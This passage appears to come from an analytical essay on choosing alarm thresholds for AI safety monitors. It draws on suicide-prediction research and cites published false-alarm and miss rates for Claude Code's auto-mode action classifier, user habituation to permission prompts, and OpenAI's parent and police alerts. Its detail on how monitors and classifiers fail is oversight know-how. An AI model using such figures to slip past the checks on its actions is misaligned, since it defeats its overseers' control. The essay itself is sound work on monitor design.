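The rule also assumes that the response does no harm when the fault is real. But a reset deletes useful history even from a broken conversation. If it does 20 units of harm whether or not the fault is real, its cutoff becomes c / (e · L), or 44%. The reminder's cutoff hardly changes.

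Rarity and harm together determine the highest false-alarm rate at which the alarms still do more good than harm. If q is the share of conversations with the fault and d is the detection rate, this limit is:

f = (q · d · e · L) / ((1 − q) · c)

With a detection rate of 90% and the same 45 units for e · L, the limits per conversation are:

| Share of conversations with the fault | Response that costs 1 | Response that costs 20 |
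|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 2.8% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 41% | 2.0% |
| 10% | Any rate | 22.5% |

The limits on the false-alarm rate differ by a factor of more than 100, even though the monitor catches the same share of failures in every case. Where any rate is acceptable, the developer could drop the monitor and send the reminder in every conversation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues likewise suggest a lower threshold for TRACER when the response is only a soft request for confirmation.

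### The same dispute in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether to act on predictions of rare events such as suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions of suicide were false, and more than half of the suicides occurred among patients classified as low-risk. According to the paper, every later study that followed patients forward in time had similar results.

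Machine learning has not removed the problem. In the studies combined in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, the models generally detected fewer than half of the cases. They raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of the other people, but precision was still very low because suicide and self-harm are rare.

Nielssen and colleagues conclude that risk assessment can't be a practical basis for preventing suicide, and that services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using these assessments to predict suicide.

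Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that low precision is not a defect by itself, because the best threshold depends on what happens to the people flagged. They cite an economic study of American primary care that assumed false alarms on 5% of patients. It found that safety planning and phone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy costs more and would require 1.7%. These thresholds allow about 124 false alarms for each correct one with safety planning and phone calls, and about 58 with the therapy.

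Fazel helped develop one of the tools that the article defends. The article acknowledges that its authors know of no study testing whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. Its argument about thresholds still holds, because a phone call does a healthy person little harm and may help, while an unnecessary hospital stay can lead to someone losing their job.

The chatbot equivalent of giving everyone better care is a default model that responds well to every distressed user. But that model can't bring in a friend or doctor, so someone still has to decide when to contact one.

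Seyedsalehi and Fazel also stress *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. The decision rule needs a probability, and a monitor's score of 0.8 can be read as one only if about 80 of every 100 conversations with that score fail. A developer who applied a 31% cutoff to uncalibrated scores might reset conversations that have only a 5% chance of a fault.

### Rates from a deployed monitor

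Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, but in *auto mode* a classifier reviews risky actions instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking checks each of these actions first. If it flags one, a slower check reasons about the action and decides whether to block it.

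| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17% figure comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier also looks for actions the user has not authorised rather than loops or drift, so its rates are useful for comparison but do not predict how well a breakdown monitor would do.

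If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would give a session with 100 checked actions a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. TRACER's 14.1% is a rate per dialogue, so it isn't necessarily worse than 0.4% per action.

Anthropic can accept this rate because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The software returns the refusal to Claude with a reason, and Claude usually finds another way to do the job. The software stops and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If every false alarm ended the session, a third of those 100-action sessions would end early.

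Data from one customer suggest that false alarms affect fewer sessions than this calculation implies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto contained a refusal. That share includes correct refusals, so at most about one session in ten had a false alarm. Many sessions probably had far fewer than 100 checked actions.

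### When people ignore the alarm

False alarms also make people pay less attention to later alarms. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but approving can become a habit.

A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

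Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. This does not explain why they got worse during the session. Ordinary tiredness could explain some of the decline, since the study did not compare long sessions with many prompts to equally long sessions with few.

The harm c should therefore include the real faults that people will later overlook and the chance that they turn the monitor off. Gemini CLI added an option to do this after complaints about interrupted work. A developer who sets a very sensitive threshold to catch every failure can end up catching fewer.

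### Harms that are hard to price

The rule requires a common scale for very different harms, but nobody can say how many novelists interrupted by false alarms would be as bad as one suicide. *Decision curve analysis revisited* treats the ratio of harms as subjective and likely to vary between doctors and between patients.

A defender of the rule can answer that any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody has stated it. A company that contacts a user's family once the probability reaches 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each correct one. Stating the ratio lets other people object to it. But some users would say the company has no right to expose their secrets to protect a stranger, whatever the ratio. Better estimates can't resolve that objection, because it concerns who makes the decision.

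Missed crises and false alarms also affect companies and users differently. If a chatbot misses a crisis, its maker may face a lawsuit and bad publicity. If it raises a false alarm, the user bears most of the embarrassment and may never complain publicly. A company that considered only its own interests might therefore set the threshold for raising an alarm too low. However, having to pay people to review alarms gives the company a reason to set it higher.

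In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI openly accepts some false alarms. It alerts parents when its reviewers find signs that a teenager is in acute distress, and it would rather send a false alarm than stay silent about a real danger. Many parents would agree, but a false alarm can hurt the teenager, for example if a parent reads too much into it and takes away the phone. Parents can opt out of the alerts. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent.

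People may also stop speaking openly. After OpenAI said it might report some conversations to the police, Futurism collected angry reactions from users and commentators. One developer thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was passing interesting conversations to the US government. A public defender worried about confidentiality when lawyers use AI to review evidence.

These reactions are not evidence that anyone changed what they wrote. If some people did, no measure of the monitor's accuracy would detect the harm, because someone who decides not to mention suicidal thoughts sets off neither a correct alarm nor a false one. That person would also miss the helpline number that ChatGPT would have given them.

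### Checking before acting

A developer can check a suspected breakdown before deciding whether to act on it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cutoffs in the probability of disease for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor does nothing below the lower cutoff, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one.

The same calculation works for a context reset that costs 20 units in a healthy conversation and saves 45 on average in a broken one. Suppose a judge can check the conversation first, at a cost of 0.5. It confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of healthy conversations. The average benefit of each choice is:

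- reset at once: 45p − 20(1 − p) = 65p − 20
- check first: 0.9 · 45p − 0.05 · 20(1 − p) − 0.5 = 41.5p − 1.5

Having the judge check a conversation is better than doing nothing when the chance of a fault, p, exceeds 3.6%, and resetting at once is better than checking when p exceeds 79%. Without the judge, the software would reset only when p exceeds 31%, so it would ignore a conversation with a 20% chance of a fault. With the judge, it can check that conversation with little downside.

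Human review works the same way but is much harder to scale. The monitor flags 10,623 people in the example of a million users. If reviewers were as accurate as that judge and made independent errors, they would confirm 567 real cases and about 500 false ones, raising precision from 5.9% to 53%. But ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI. At the same rates, about 10.6 million people would need a review every week. If each review took ten minutes, that would take roughly 44,000 full-time reviewers. A small team can work only if the automated stage flags far fewer people, which normally means missing more of those in danger.

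Consent can lower the harm of a false alarm. Someone who has named a Trusted Contact has agreed in advance that the contact may get a message by mistake. If consent reduced that harm from 200 units to 50, the cutoff for sending the message would fall from 17% to about 5%.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles threats to other people. Automated systems flag an account, trained reviewers read the conversation in context, and the most serious cases get a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. Users can appeal a ban, so a mistaken ban is partly reversible, but an appeal can't undo a police visit.

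### Missed cases

Strict thresholds for raising an alarm can also harm people, because they miss some who are in danger. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published a test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that testers could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts without triggering an alert to the linked parent account. OpenAI disputes the result, saying that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.

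In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, alerts arrived for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The testers infer that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. If they are right, the system avoids false alarms about a single dark remark but, like most monitors that add up evidence, is slow to react to someone who is in danger on the first day.

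The testers also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals they considered necessary. This is harder to excuse than a missing alert to a parent, because showing a helpline number to a teenager who doesn't need it does almost no harm, so the cutoff under the decision rule is very low. OpenAI replied that, in its own larger data, ChatGPT was showing more helplines to under-18s, but it could do so and still miss many necessary referrals. The test also can't show how often healthy teenagers set off alerts, and OpenAI would have to report that rate for anyone to judge the alert threshold.

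OpenAI's automated system flagged a user's account in 2025, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned the user that June. It did not contact the police, because it had found no credible and imminent planning. The user later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

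OpenAI has since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible to allow for users who are dangerous but do not discuss a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT. O'Leary writes that the company would report the same account if it found it today.

The attack is a strong reason to reconsider the old threshold, but a single missed case isn't enough to set a new one. Suppose the looser criteria send 1,000 more accounts to the police, and one of those users would have killed several people. Many people would consider the extra reports worthwhile if an officer only reads a file, but fewer would if armed police go to 1,000 homes. The letter promises more work on transparency about police reports. To judge the new threshold, the public would need to know how many accounts OpenAI reports, what the police do with the reports, and how many of the reported users turn out to be harmless.
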